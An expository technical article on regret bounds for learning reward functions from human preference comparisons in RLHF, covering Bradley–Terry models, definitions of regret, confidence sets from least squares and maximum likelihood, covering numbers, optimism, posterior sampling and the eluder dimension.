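# Regret bounds for learning a reward function from human preference feedback

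## Learning a reward from comparisons while acting on it

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error to maximize reward, using a reward function that scores each outcome. Nobody can write a reliable reward function for goals such as a helpful answer or a comfortable drive, but people can compare two attempts and say which they prefer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses these comparisons to learn a reward function and then trains the agent on it. Developers of large language models use RLHF to make their models more helpful and truthful, and researchers have also applied it to robots and games.

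An agent that acts while it learns makes mistakes. Regret measures how much less reward it earns than the best possible agent would have, added up over every attempt. A regret bound is a theorem that caps this total for every true reward function in a stated set. Typically the cap grows like the square root of the number of attempts, so total regret can keep rising while the average per attempt falls towards zero.

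### One round of learning

The first example is a language model that produces two answers to each prompt. A person marks the better one. The learner (the training algorithm) then refits its reward function to all the comparisons so far and adjusts the model before the next prompt. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026) call this loop online RLHF in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*. In offline RLHF, the learner gets a fixed set of comparisons and can't collect more.

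The general version has more steps. An agent finds itself in some state, picks an action, lands in a new state, and repeats this H times. Those H steps make up an episode, and the sequence of states and actions is a trajectory. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing: given what has happened so far, it assigns a probability to each possible next action. A language model is a policy, and its whole response is one trajectory. In the protocol that Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *Human-in-the-loop*, study, each of K episodes runs as follows:

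1. The learner chooses two policies, using everything it saw in earlier episodes.
2. It runs each policy once and gets two trajectories.
3. A person reports which trajectory is better. The report is a single bit, with no score and no credit for individual steps.
4. The learner updates its estimates and begins the next episode.

Other work changes which trajectories are compared. Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, run one new policy per episode and compare its trajectory with one from a fixed reference policy, such as an older model that someone has already approved. Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, compare against one fixed trajectory. They consult the person only when the reward estimate is too uncertain, so they count human labels separately from episodes. When each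 episode is a single decision, researchers refer to T rounds instead of K episodes.

### From reward gaps to preference probabilities

The learner starts with a reward class, a set of candidate reward functions. The class might contain every weighted sum of d known features of an answer, or every function that a particular neural network can compute as its weights vary. Nearly all the theory assumes realizability, which means that the true reward function is one of the candidates. Foster and Rakhlin (2023) show in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* that under realizability the excess squared prediction error of any candidate equals its average squared distance from the truth, so a learner that predicts well has found a function close to the true one. Without realizability, the best predictor in the class might still be a poor description of what people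 want.

People are inconsistent, so the theory also needs a model of their answers. A link function σ is an increasing function that turns a gap in reward into a probability of preference:

P(first preferred to second) = σ(r(first) − r(second)).

The Bradley–Terry model uses the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), as its link function, which converts the reward gap between two answers into the probability that a person picks the better one. If the answers have rewards 2 and 1, the gap is 1 and the probability is 1/(1 + e^(−1)), or about 73%. A gap of 2 raises it to 88%, and a gap of 0 gives 50%. The Thurstone model uses the normal cumulative distribution function instead, so a gap of 1 gives about 84%. A reward of 2 therefore has no meaning until the link function is specified.

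The model also rules out circular preferences, because no reward function fits them. If most people prefer A to B and B to C, then A must have the highest reward, so most people must also prefer A to C.

The formula depends only on the gap between two rewards, so comparisons cannot determine the rewards' absolute level. Rewards of 2 and 1 produce the same preference probabilities as rewards of 102 and 101. The ambiguity is greater for language models because people compare answers to the same prompt. Chen and colleagues note in their monograph that adding a different constant to the rewards for each prompt leaves the likelihood of the data unchanged.

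The constants do not change which policy is best, because every policy faces the same prompts and so its value rises by the same amount. Shi and colleagues avoid the issue by stating their guarantees for the comparison function, which gives the probability that the first of two outcomes wins and does not depend on the constants. The constants can still mislead a learning algorithm. Many algorithms choose, among the reward functions that fit the data, the one that gives the highest value. Adding 100 to a reward function raises that value by 100 without changing the fit, so an algorithm could favour a reward function only because of its constant. The monograph prevents this by subtracting the value of some fixed policy, which cancels the constant.

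A learner also needs to know the size of the gaps, which it can recover only through the link. A judge who never errs ranks A above B above C whether B is nearly as good as A or nearly as bad as C. This ranking doesn't determine whether a policy that always yields B is better than one that yields A or C with equal odds. An ordinary judge sometimes picks the worse outcome, and the frequency of these errors shows how close the two outcomes are. Wang and colleagues prove that the best policy can be impossible to identify if the learner does not know the link, or if the link has no minimum slope.

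### Three definitions of regret

The most common definition counts lost reward. Write V(π) for the expected reward of policy π and V* for the highest value any policy can reach. If the learner uses policy πₖ in episode k, then

Reg(K) = [V* − V(π₁)] + … + [V* − V(π_K)].

In *Human-in-the-loop*, Chen and colleagues instead define regret by how often the best policy would beat the policies the learner runs. The best policy, π*, is one whose trajectory a person prefers to that of any other policy at least half the time. The learner runs two policies in each episode, and each adds to the regret the probability that π* beats it, minus one half. This definition requires a best policy to exist, but not a reward function.

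Shi and colleagues evaluate each policy by comparing it with their fixed reference policy π₀. Let L(π) be the probability that a trajectory from π beats one from π₀, and let L* be the highest such probability that any policy attains. The regret in episode k is L* − L(πₖ), where πₖ is the policy used in that episode.

These totals are in different units, and a small calculation shows how far apart they can be. Suppose that each policy always yields the same outcome, that the best policy's outcome has reward 2, and that the learner's has reward 1. Under the Bradley–Terry model:

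| Definition of regret | Cost of one run of the learner's policy |
|---|---|
| Lost reward | 1 |
| Lost wins against the best policy | 0.23 |
| Shortfall against a reference with reward 0 | 0.15 |
| Shortfall against a reference with reward −4 | 0.004 |

The mistake is the same in every row, but it barely shows when the reference is weak, because both policies beat a weak reference almost every time.

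When outcomes are random, which policy is best can even depend on the definition of regret. Compare a safe policy that always earns reward 1 with a gamble that earns 10 one time in five and 0 otherwise. The gamble has twice the expected reward, but a person who sees one trajectory from each prefers the safe one about 58% of the time, because the gamble usually earns nothing. If these are the only options, a learner that always plays safe has zero regret in lost wins, but it loses one unit of expected reward per episode, so its regret in lost reward grows linearly. If policies are measured against a reference, the better one depends on the reference. The safe policy does better against a reference with reward 1, and the gamble does better against a reference with reward 5 (it wins 20% of the time, the safe policy 2%). Comparing regret across papers is therefore little help in judging which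 algorithm is better until one has checked how each paper defines regret.

### From a regret bound to a number of episodes

A regret bound also gives a bound on how much data it takes to find one good policy. If the learner runs for K episodes and we pick one of its K policies uniformly at random, the expected shortfall of that policy is the average of the K shortfalls, which is Reg(K)/K.

Suppose the theorem gives Reg(K) ≤ √(CK), where C contains every factor that does not depend on K. Then the expected shortfall is at most √(CK)/K = √(C/K), which falls to ε once K reaches C/ε². With C = 400 and ε = 0.1, that takes 40,000 episodes, and halving ε quadruples the number. The same argument works for other growth rates, and *Settling the Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives the general rule that regret of f·K^(1−α) translates into (f/ε)^(1/α) episodes. The accuracy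 ε has the same units as the regret, so a bound on lost wins yields a policy that is close to the best in wins.

Even when the expected shortfall is ε, the shortfall from a particular draw can be larger. By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity exceeds three times its mean with probability at most 1/3. Jin and colleagues, who set out the conversion in *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?* (2018), therefore guarantee a shortfall within three times the average regret with probability at least 2/3. Guaranteeing a shortfall within ε with probability 1 − δ this way requires an average regret below εδ, which takes C/(εδ)² episodes under a √(CK) regret bound. For 90% confidence, that is 100 times the C/ε² episodes needed for an expected shortfall of ε. *Optimistic PAC Reinforcement Learning* (2022) warns that this count is not always a good guide to how many episodes an algorithm needs, and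 that regret bounds tailored to the difficulty of an individual problem do not convert this way.

A √K regret bound is a stronger guarantee than a bound of order 1/ε² on the samples needed to find an ε-optimal policy. A learner with only the sample bound can search for such a policy for some episodes and then follow it for the rest. By the formula in *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?*, this gives regret of order K^(2/3), which is worse than √K, because every episode of the search may incur the maximum regret.

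### Why the learner must explore

Foster and Rakhlin show that repeatedly fitting a reward function to the data and acting on the best fit can fail, even with just two options and numerical rewards. In their example, option 1 always gives a reward of 1/2. Option 2 gives 1 with probability 3/4 and 0 otherwise, so it is better on average. The learner tries each option once and from then on picks whichever has the higher average so far. With probability 1/4, option 2 gives 0 on its single trial. The learner then never chooses it again and averages 1/4 less reward than it could in every later round. More data does not help, because all the new data concern option 1. This greedy rule fails because the learner sees only the rewards of the options it chooses, and it would work well if the learner could see both rewards each round.

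Reward models trained on comparisons have the same weakness, though it is harder to see. Suppose that all the comparisons so far are between short answers. Two functions in the reward class may assign the same reward to every short answer but very different rewards to long ones, so both fit the data equally well. If the learner adopts the one that overrates long answers, the next policy will produce long answers, because the fitted reward is highest there. Accuracy on past comparisons doesn't prevent this, because optimising the policy moves it away from the short answers that were compared.

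If both answers come from a policy that always gives the same response, the person is comparing two identical answers, so the label is random and carries no information about the reward.

Wang and colleagues point out that, without a good dataset already available, collecting the samples needed to learn the whole reward function before acting means solving an exploration problem at least as hard as reinforcement learning itself. The learner therefore has to explore while it acts, and the regret bound has to include the reward lost to that exploration.

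The size of C depends on how much one observation reveals about other options. For A options with no structure and noisy numerical rewards, Chen and colleagues derive regret of order √(AT), up to logarithmic factors, and no algorithm can improve on that in the worst case. C is therefore roughly the number of options. For a language model, the options are all possible responses, so the bound is too large to be useful. Restricting the reward class can help, because when rewards depend on d features, a comparison between two answers also provides information about unseen answers.

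When the reward function is assumed to belong to a given class, the regret bound depends on two properties of that class instead of the number of options. The first is its richness, measured by covering numbers. The richer the class, the more comparisons the learner needs to tell the true function from the others despite inconsistent human answers. The second is its eluder dimension, which measures how often the learner can still encounter a case where the functions that fit its data disagree. In *Human-in-the-loop*, Chen and colleagues prove a regret bound that grows as √K times a polynomial in the horizon H and a complexity d that combines the two.

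Neither quantity can replace the other. Suppose there are N outcomes and N candidate reward functions, each of which gives reward 1 to a single outcome and 0 to the others. The amount of data needed to overcome noise when telling the candidates apart grows only with the logarithm of N, but the learner may have to try most of the N outcomes before it finds the one with reward 1.

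## From noisy labels to a confidence set: least squares and covering numbers

A learner that cannot yet identify the true reward function can still rule out candidates that fit its data badly. The remaining candidates form the confidence set, which must contain the true function even though people answer inconsistently, and which should shrink as labels accumulate. A short proof shows that least squares gives such a set for almost any reward class.

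### Labels as noisy measurements

Write each label as y = f*(x) + ε, where x is the input that a person judges, f* is the unknown true function, and ε is noise that averages to zero for every x. If people rate single answers, x is an answer and f*(x) is its average rating. If people compare answers, x is a pair, y is 1 when the first answer wins and 0 when it loses, and f* is the comparison function. Suppose the first answer wins 73% of the time. Then f*(x) = 0.73, and the noise is 0.27 after a win and −0.73 after a loss, which averages to zero. (Labels with a systematic error break this condition.)

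With comparisons, least squares estimates preference probabilities. *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits* (Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes, 2026) points out that least squares can't estimate the rewards directly, because no label measures a reward. The learner has to invert the link function to recover them, which makes errors larger wherever the link is nearly flat.

The noise also needs light tails. It is σ-sub-Gaussian if

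E[exp(λε)] ≤ exp(λ²σ²/2) for every real number λ.

Here σ is the scale of the noise, not the link function. Normal noise with standard deviation σ meets the condition with equality. A large λ puts most of the weight on large errors, so the condition limits how probable they can be, and |ε| exceeds u with probability at most 2·exp(−u²/(2σ²)).

For a 0/1 label, σ = 1/2 always works. The function log E[exp(λε)] is zero at λ = 0, and its slope there is zero because the noise has mean zero. Its second derivative at any λ is the variance of a variable that takes two values 1 apart, which has the form q(1 − q) and so is at most 1/4. Integrating twice shows that the function is at most λ²/8, which equals λ²σ²/2 when σ = 1/2. No smaller σ works for every pair, because the label of an evenly matched pair has a standard deviation of 1/2.

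The same reasoning applies to any noise confined to an interval, with σ equal to half the interval's length. For a rating from 1 to 5, σ is therefore at most 2.

### The least-squares estimate and the set around it

Before round t the learner has t − 1 labels. The squared loss of a candidate f is

L(f) = Σ (f(x_s) − y_s)²,

summed over the past rounds s. The least-squares estimate f̂ is the candidate with the smallest loss. The confidence set contains every f in the class with

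Σ (f(x_s) − f̂(x_s))² ≤ β.

Whether f belongs to the set depends only on how far it is from f̂ at inputs the learner has already tried. The set may exclude the true function if β is too small, and it keeps functions that fit the data poorly if β is too large. The derivation below, from Russo and Van Roy's *Learning to Optimize Via Posterior Sampling* (2013), finds a safe β.

### A bet against the truth

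Choose one wrong function f before seeing any data, and let g_s = f(x_s) − f*(x_s) be its error at the input of round s. Expanding the squares gives

L(f) − L(f*) = Σ g_s² − 2 Σ g_s ε_s.

The first sum measures how far f is from the true function. The second measures how closely the noise happens to align with f's errors. So f fits the data better than the true function only if the second sum exceeds the first.

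To bound the luck, imagine a gambler who starts with 1 and whose wealth is multiplied in round s by

exp(2λ g_s ε_s − 2λ²σ² g_s²).

The sub-Gaussian condition, with 2λg_s in place of λ, implies that this factor averages at most 1. The game is fair or worse. In such a game the chance of ever turning 1 into 1/δ is at most δ, which follows from applying Markov's inequality at the moment the gambler first gets there. Probabilists call this wealth process an exponential martingale (or a supermartingale, when the game is worse than fair). Taking logarithms, with probability at least 1 − δ the following holds in every round:

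2 Σ g_s ε_s ≤ log(1/δ)/λ + 2λσ² Σ g_s².

Russo and Van Roy set λ = 1/(4σ²). The right-hand side becomes 4σ² log(1/δ) plus half the penalty, so the other half of the penalty survives:

L(f) ≥ L(f*) + ½ Σ g_s² − 4σ² log(1/δ).

A smaller λ would preserve more of the penalty but raise the constant in front of the logarithm.

### Why the learner may choose its own inputs

Textbook results on least squares often assume that the inputs are independent. An exploring agent violates this assumption because it chooses each comparison based on earlier answers. The betting argument works however the learner chooses x_s, because picking x_s fixes the error g_s before the person answers. The proof then requires only that the noise in the answer has mean zero and is sub-Gaussian, given everything that happened before.

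The learner must keep every label. If it dropped comparisons based on their labels, the noise in the remaining ones would no longer average to zero. It can stop after any round, because the inequality holds for all rounds simultaneously.

Foster and Rakhlin's greedy learner can fail even when this guarantee holds, because it stops choosing the better option after one unlucky trial. Its estimate for that option is 0 and the truth is 3/4, so the squared distance on that trial is 0.56, whereas β is at least 6 with σ = 1/2 and δ = 0.05. The truth is therefore still in the confidence set, but the greedy rule uses only f̂ to choose an option.

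### From one function to a thousand

The inequality above holds for a function chosen before the data arrive. The learner chooses f̂ afterwards, because it fits the data well, so the inequality doesn't apply to it directly. We therefore need the inequality to hold for every candidate at once. If there are N candidates and the inequality fails for each with probability at most δ/N, then by a union bound it fails for at least one of them with probability at most δ. This changes the log(1/δ) in the inequality to log(N/δ).

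Under realizability f* is itself a candidate, so f̂, which has the smallest loss of all, satisfies L(f̂) ≤ L(f*). Substituting f̂ for f leaves

Σ (f̂(x_s) − f*(x_s))² ≤ 8σ² log(N/δ).

For a finite class, β is the right-hand side. With this β, the true function belongs to the confidence set in every round with probability at least 1 − δ.

If there are 1,000 candidate comparison functions, with σ = 1/2 and δ = 0.05, then β is 2·log(20,000), or about 19.8. It rises to 24.4 with 10,000 candidates and 33.6 with a million. Each tenfold increase in the number of candidates, or tenfold cut in δ, adds 4.6 to β.

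With β = 19.8, the confidence set excludes nothing for the first 19 labels, because two probabilities never differ by more than 1. After 2,000 labels, the average squared distance between f̂ and f* on the pairs compared so far is at most 19.8/2,000, so the root-mean-square error is at most 0.10, or ten percentage points. Halving this bound takes four times as many labels.

This is an average over past inputs, so it does little to constrain the estimate for a pair that people compared only once, which could be wrong by any amount. The set's width at an input is the largest difference between the values of any two of its members there, and the regret bound comes from adding up these widths over the rounds.

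### Covers for infinite classes

Even a reward function with one adjustable weight gives infinitely many candidates, so log N is infinite and the union bound fails. But most of those candidates are nearly identical. An α-cover of a function class F is a finite set of functions such that every function in F lies within α of one of them at every input. The covering number N(F, α) is the size of the smallest α-cover of F.

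Russo and Van Roy apply the union bound to the cover and then account for the rounding. If the functions take values between 0 and C, the result is

β = 8σ² log(N(F, α)/δ) + 2αt(8C + √(8σ² log(4t²/δ))),

and the true function lies in every confidence set, in all rounds, with probability at least 1 − 2δ.

The first term comes from the noise. Its factor of 8 is twice the earlier 4 because only half of the penalty remained. The covering number appears because the learner chooses f̂ after seeing the data.

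The second term bounds the error from replacing f by its nearest neighbour in the cover. This replacement changes each squared error by at most α times a multiple of the largest values and labels involved, and these changes add up over t rounds. The 8C comes from the size of the functions and of the average labels. The square root comes from a separate bound on the largest noise seen so far, which the proof needs because sub-Gaussian noise has no upper limit. That bound can also fail with probability δ, so the total failure probability is 2δ.

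A finer cover reduces the rounding term but contains more functions. Suppose t = 1,000, C = 1, σ = 1/2 and δ = 0.05. With α = 0.01, the rounding term is about 281, far more than the noise term in the example above. With α = 1/t² = 10⁻⁶, it is 0.03. For many classes, the finer cover adds little to the noise term, because that term grows only with the logarithm of the cover's size.

*Model-based Reinforcement Learning and the Eluder Dimension* (Osband and Van Roy, 2014) proves the same formula for functions with vector outputs, so a learner can also use it for a model that predicts the next state.

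### How large the covering number is

In a linear class, f(x) is a weighted sum of d known features. If no feature vector is longer than γ, moving the weight vector by a distance η changes f by at most γη at any input. A grid over the possible weight vectors with spacing about α/γ therefore covers the class to within α. The number of grid points grows like (1/α)^d, so log N grows like d·log(1/α).

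A generalized linear class passes the weighted sum through a fixed increasing function of bounded slope. The same grid works, and log N again grows like d·log(1/α). Bradley–Terry comparisons with linear rewards belong to this class, where the input is the difference between the two answers' features. Any cover of a reward class also gives a cover of its comparison functions. If two reward functions differ by at most 2α everywhere, their reward gaps differ by at most 4α. The logistic function's slope never exceeds 1/4, so their preference probabilities differ by at most α.

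| Class | log N(F, α) | β with α = 1/t² | Kolmogorov dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| M functions | at most log M | 8σ² log(M/δ), taking α = 0 | 0 |
| Linear, d features | order d·log(1/α) | order d·log(t/δ) | at most d |
| Generalized linear, d features | order d·log(1/α) | order d·log(t/δ) | at most d |

The last column is the limit (strictly, the limit superior) of log N(F, α)/log(1/α) as α shrinks to zero. It records how fast the covering number grows as the cover becomes finer, and it ignores details such as the length of the feature vectors. With α = δ = 1/t², Russo and Van Roy's formula becomes

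β = 16σ²(1 + dim_K + o(1)) log t,

where dim_K is the Kolmogorov dimension and o(1) stands for a term that vanishes as t grows. (Their printed statement omits the σ², which appears in the proof.)

Some classes have no finite Kolmogorov dimension. For example, for the class of all functions on the unit interval with values in [0, 1] and slope at most 1, log N grows like 1/α. Choosing α = 1/t² would then make β grow like t². The α that minimizes β is about 1/√t, which makes β grow like √t, compared with log t for classes with finite Kolmogorov dimension.

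Linear classes are much smaller than this, but the constants are still large. Consider Bradley–Terry comparisons with d = 10 features, where feature and weight vectors have length at most 1. The covering number is at most (1 + 1/α)^d by a standard volume argument. After 1,000 labels, with σ = 1/2 and δ = 0.05 as before, β is about 282. This allows a typical error of 0.53, whereas always guessing 50% gives an error of at most 0.5. Guaranteeing a typical error of 0.10 takes roughly 43,000 labels, compared with about 2,000 for the class of 1,000 functions. Doubling the number of features nearly doubles β.

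Such figures are upper limits from a proof, and smaller values can work in practice. Russo and Van Roy ran a simulation with a 10-feature linear reward, 100 options and numerical rewards. An algorithm that used a confidence bound with a theoretically derived radius had an average regret of 198.7 over 1,000 rounds. Tuning the radius by trial and error, with the same form of bound, reduced average regret to 68.9. Their confidence sets differed from the ones derived here, but the gap suggests that a provably safe radius can be much larger than an agent needs.

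### Maximum likelihood

Developers usually fit reward models by maximum likelihood, choosing the function that gives the observed labels the highest probability. This is the same as minimizing the log loss. If a function assigns probability p to the first answer winning, its log loss is −log p when that answer wins and −log(1 − p) when it loses.

The betting argument is simpler here. Let the gambler's wealth be the probability that a fixed f assigns to all the labels so far, divided by the probability that f* assigns to them. If the true probability of a win is p and f gives q, the wealth is multiplied by q/p after a win and by (1 − q)/(1 − p) after a loss. The expected value of this factor is 1. So, with probability at least 1 − δ, the total log loss of f never falls more than log(1/δ) below that of f*.

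A union bound over N functions then gives the confidence set, which contains every function whose total log loss is within log(N/δ) of the smallest in the class. For 1,000 functions and δ = 0.05, the allowance is 9.9. It doesn't include σ because the likelihood already specifies how noisy each label is. The set also has a different shape from the least-squares set, since membership depends on how well a function fits the labels and not directly on its distance from the best fit.

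*Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2023) uses a set of this form for a fixed collection of n independently drawn comparisons. The allowance is a constant times log(N/δ), where N is now a bracketing number.

A bracket consists of a lower and an upper function, and contains every function that lies between the two at every input. Its width is the difference between them, summed over the two possible labels. The bracketing number at ε is the smallest number of brackets of width at most ε that together contain the whole class.

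We need brackets for log loss because a small change in probability can change the loss enormously. For example, if one function gives a label probability 0.001 and its neighbour gives it 0, the neighbour's loss is infinite when that label occurs. The upper function of a bracket avoids this because it gives each label at least as much probability as any function inside the bracket. Its two probabilities may sum to as much as 1 + ε, so the gambler's wealth can grow by that factor per round on average. With ε = 1/n, the growth over n rounds is at most (1 + 1/n)^n, which is less than e. This adds 1 to the allowance.

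This calculation doesn't require the comparisons to be independent either. *Bootstrapping LLMs via Preference-Based Policy Optimization* (2025) contains a likelihood bound of this kind for comparisons between a changing policy and a reference policy, with bracketing numbers at scale 1/k after k rounds.

For comparisons, bracketing numbers are hardly larger than covering numbers. Shifting each function in an α-cover up and down by α gives brackets of width 4α, which is 2α for each of the two labels. In the other direction, Feng and Fu (2025), in *Thompson Sampling in Online RLHF with General Function Approximation*, note that the covering number at ε is at most the bracketing number at 2ε. Zhan and colleagues conclude that the two are of the same order in this setting. For linear rewards with d features, they bound the logarithm of the bracketing number by order d·log(1/ε), where the log factor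 also depends on the size of the features and weights.

An ordinary cover is enough when rewards are bounded. Ben Yahmed and colleagues assume rewards between −S and S, which keeps every probability away from 0 and 1. They then cover the class of differences in log loss between each candidate and the true function. Their allowance has the same logarithmic form but much larger constants. For 1,000 functions, S = 1 and δ = 0.05, it is about 2,190 after 1,000 rounds, compared with 9.9 from the direct argument for a finite class.

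### When log loss is tighter

Squared loss penalizes errors of the same size equally. Suppose the first answer in one pair has a 50% chance of being preferred and f says 55%, while in another pair the true chance is 99% and f says 94%. Both errors raise the expected squared loss by 0.0025 per label, but they raise the expected log loss by 0.005 and 0.033 respectively. The second error is much easier to detect, because f predicts that the second answer wins 6% of the time and soon looks wrong when that happens only 1% of the time. The expected excess log loss passes the allowance of 9.9 after about 2,000 labels in the first case and about 300 in the second.

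The formal argument goes through the squared Hellinger distance, which for two label probabilities p and q is

h² = ½(√p − √q)² + ½(√(1 − p) − √(1 − q))².

*The Central Role of the Loss Function in Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Kallus and Sun, 2024) shows that fitting by log loss makes the average h² fall like log(N/δ)/n. The difference |p − q| is at most a constant times (√(p(1 − p))·h + h²). When people nearly always agree, p(1 − p) is close to zero, so the h² term, which shrinks faster than h, dominates.

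*Second-Order Bounds for [0,1]-Valued Regression via Betting Loss* (2025) gives the constants for a finite class. With probability at least 1 − δ, the average error of the log-loss estimate is at most

8√(v·log(N/δ)/n) + 4·log(N/δ)/n,

where v is the average of p(1 − p) over the inputs. The table compares this with the least-squares guarantee for 1,000 functions, 10,000 labels and δ = 0.05. The comparison is rough, because the log-loss figure bounds the mean error on new pairs from the same source and the least-squares figure bounds the root-mean-square error on past pairs.

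| Share of people who prefer the more popular answer | Log-loss guarantee | Least-squares guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.130 | 0.045 |
| 90% | 0.079 | 0.045 |
| 99% | 0.029 | 0.045 |
| 100% | 0.004 | 0.045 |

With these constants, log loss gives the smaller guarantee only when at least about 97% of people agree. It isn't necessarily the worse estimator at 90% agreement, because the factor of 8 comes from the proof. But the rates do differ, since with unanimous labels the log-loss guarantee falls like 1/n, while the least-squares guarantee falls like 1/√n regardless of the labels.

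Wang, Kallus and Sun find the same split in the quality of decisions. In their simplest setting, the learner sees n examples, each with the cost of every available action, and then picks actions by predicted cost. If the best policy has almost no cost, the excess cost falls at a rate of 1/n when the learner fits by log loss, but can fall as slowly as 1/√n when it fits by squared loss. In the worst case, both rates are 1/√n.

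The average of a 0/1 label is the probability of a 1, so a model with the right average has the whole distribution right. Ratings from 1 to 5 can have the same average but different distributions, so full maximum likelihood requires a class that contains the true distribution, whereas least squares requires only a class that contains the true average. Wang, Kallus and Sun note that requiring the true distribution is a stricter form of realizability, and that a class of distributions can also be larger than a class of averages.

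For comparisons under Bradley–Terry, log loss has a further advantage when the learner wants rewards and not just probabilities. The logistic function's slope at any reward gap is p(1 − p), which is also the variance of the label. Where the slope is small, a small error in probability corresponds to a large error in reward, but the labels are also nearly deterministic, which makes small errors in probability easier to detect. Least squares doesn't use this extra precision. Let κ be the largest value of one over the slope across the possible reward gaps. Converting a uniform bound on squared probability error into one on squared reward error multiplies the bound by κ², a factor that appears in Zhan and colleagues' sample count. An analysis that uses the low variance can reduce this factor to κ. For linear rewards, *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a confidence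 ellipsoid around the maximum-likelihood weights whose squared radius grows like κ(log(1/δ) + d·log t). With rewards between −5 and 5, κ is about 22,000, so replacing κ² with κ reduces the number of labels required by the bound by that factor.

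## The eluder dimension and the regret bound it gives

The width of the confidence set at an input is the largest difference between the values its members assign to that input. If the learner chooses inputs by optimism or posterior sampling, its regret is at most the sum of the widths at those inputs, plus a small term for the chance that the set does not contain the true function. The remaining step is to bound how often the width can be large.

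The argument is simplest when each label measures the reward itself. Suppose a person gives a single answer a thumbs up or a thumbs down, and the reward f*(x) is the share of people who would approve of answer x. The labels are 0 or 1, so σ = 1/2 and the least-squares confidence set applies unchanged.

### Optimism

For every input x, an optimistic learner works out the highest reward that any function in the confidence set gives it. Call this U(x). The learner then picks the input x_t with the largest U. Let x* be the truly best input. If the confidence set contains f*, then

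f*(x*) ≤ U(x*) ≤ U(x_t).

U(x*) is at least f*(x*) because f* is one of the functions in the set, and U(x_t) is at least U(x*) because the learner chose x_t to maximize U. Subtracting f*(x_t) gives

f*(x*) − f*(x_t) ≤ U(x_t) − f*(x_t) ≤ w_t(x_t),

where w_t(x_t) is the width at x_t in round t. Adding this up over all rounds bounds the regret by the sum of the widths.

The right-hand side doesn't depend on the best input x*, so the learner can have low regret without knowing how good x* is. If U(x_t) was about right, the learner lost little. If U(x_t) was far too high, the learner lost something but also got a label at an input where the set was wide.

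A greedy learner lacks this protection because its loss depends on its error about an option it may never try. In Foster and Rakhlin's two-option example, an optimistic learner would try the better option again after its unlucky first trial. One label doesn't rule out any reward function in the class, so U for that option is still as high as the class allows.

### Posterior sampling

In posterior sampling, or Thompson sampling, the learner starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the reward class, and updates it to a posterior after each label. In each round it draws one function from the posterior and picks the input that this function scores highest, so it needs no confidence set.

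Russo and Van Roy found that U still gives a regret bound, although this algorithm never computes it. Suppose the true function really was drawn from the prior. Then, given everything seen so far, the drawn function and the true function have the same distribution, and so do their best inputs, x_t and x*. U depends only on what the learner has seen, so U(x_t) and U(x*) have the same expected value. It follows that

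E[f*(x*) − f*(x_t)] = E[U(x_t) − f*(x_t)] + E[f*(x*) − U(x*)].

The difference f*(x*) − U(x*) can be positive only if f* is outside the confidence set. Setting δ = 1/(2T) in the analysis makes this rare enough to add at most C to the total, where C is the largest possible reward. The other term is again at most the width at x_t.

This identity holds for any U that depends only on past data. We can therefore bound the regret of posterior sampling using the best confidence set we can construct, whereas the bound for an optimistic learner applies only to the set it uses.

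A drawback of posterior sampling is that its bound covers only Bayesian regret, which is an average over the prior, while optimism has a guarantee for each true function. Still, by Markov's inequality, the prior puts a probability of at most 1/10 on true functions for which posterior sampling's expected regret is more than ten times the bound. Russo and Van Roy also show that if the correct prior's density is never more than three times the assumed prior's, the Bayesian regret is at most three times what it would be if the assumed prior were correct.

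Posterior sampling can also be much easier to compute. If rewards are linear and the options fill a region bounded by linear inequalities, a standard optimistic algorithm has to solve an NP-hard problem to choose an option, while posterior sampling only has to solve a linear program.

### When old inputs settle a new one

Widths shrink quickly if each label also reveals the reward of many other inputs. Russo and Van Roy, in *Eluder Dimension and the Sample Complexity of Optimistic Exploration*, compare the problem to a politician hiding her true position from reporters, where each statement she makes must not clearly follow from her earlier ones. The eluder dimension corresponds to the largest number of such statements she can make while still hiding her position.

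Formally, an input x is ε-dependent on earlier inputs x₁, …, x_n if every pair of functions f and g in the reward class with

√(Σ (f(x_i) − g(x_i))²) ≤ ε

also satisfies |f(x) − g(x)| ≤ ε. Otherwise x is ε-independent of them, which means that two functions can nearly agree on every earlier input and still differ by more than ε at x. The eluder dimension dim_E(F, ε) is the length of the longest sequence of inputs in which, for some single ε′ ≥ ε, each input is ε′-independent of those before it. Allowing a larger ε′ ensures that the dimension never rises as ε rises, which the proof of the regret bound needs.

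The eluder dimension generalizes linear independence to classes of reward functions that aren't linear and to values that the learner knows only approximately. If rewards are linear in d features and the labels have no noise, the reward of x follows from earlier rewards whenever the feature vector of x is a linear combination of earlier ones. The longest sequence in which no feature vector is a linear combination of earlier ones has length d.

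Approximation makes a difference even with a single feature. Let f(x) = wx, where w lies between −1 and 1 and x between 0 and 1. One exact measurement at any x above 0 reveals w, so the linear dimension is 1. At ε = 0.1, however, the eluder dimension is 10. The longest sequence consists of inputs just above

0.05, 0.05, 0.07, 0.10, 0.14, 0.20, 0.28, 0.40, 0.57 and 0.80.

A small input gives little information about w, so the value at a larger input can still be hard to predict. To be independent, each input must exceed the square root of the sum of the squares of all earlier inputs. The eleventh would have to exceed 1.13, which is out of range. Halving ε allows two more inputs, so the dimension grows like log(1/ε).

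For a finite set of inputs, the eluder dimension is at most the number of inputs, because every input is ε-dependent on itself. In *Understanding the Eluder Dimension*, Li, Foster and colleagues (2021) use a variant that fixes one function of each pair to be f*, then takes the largest value over all choices of f*. This variant is never larger than the original dimension and works just as well in the regret proofs.

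### How often the width can be large

Russo and Van Roy prove that, during the first T rounds, the width at the chosen input exceeds ε at most

(4β/ε² + 1) · dim_E(F, ε)

times, where β is the radius of the confidence set in round T (it never shrinks from one round to the next). Call an input wide if the width exceeded ε when the learner chose it. The proof shows that a wide input can depend on only a few separate groups of earlier inputs, and then that a long run of wide inputs would have to include one that depends on many.

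At a wide input x_t, the confidence set contains two functions f and g that differ by more than ε. The squared differences between f and g over any group of earlier inputs on which x_t is ε-dependent must then add up to more than ε², because a sum of ε² or less would mean that f and g are within ε of each other at x_t.

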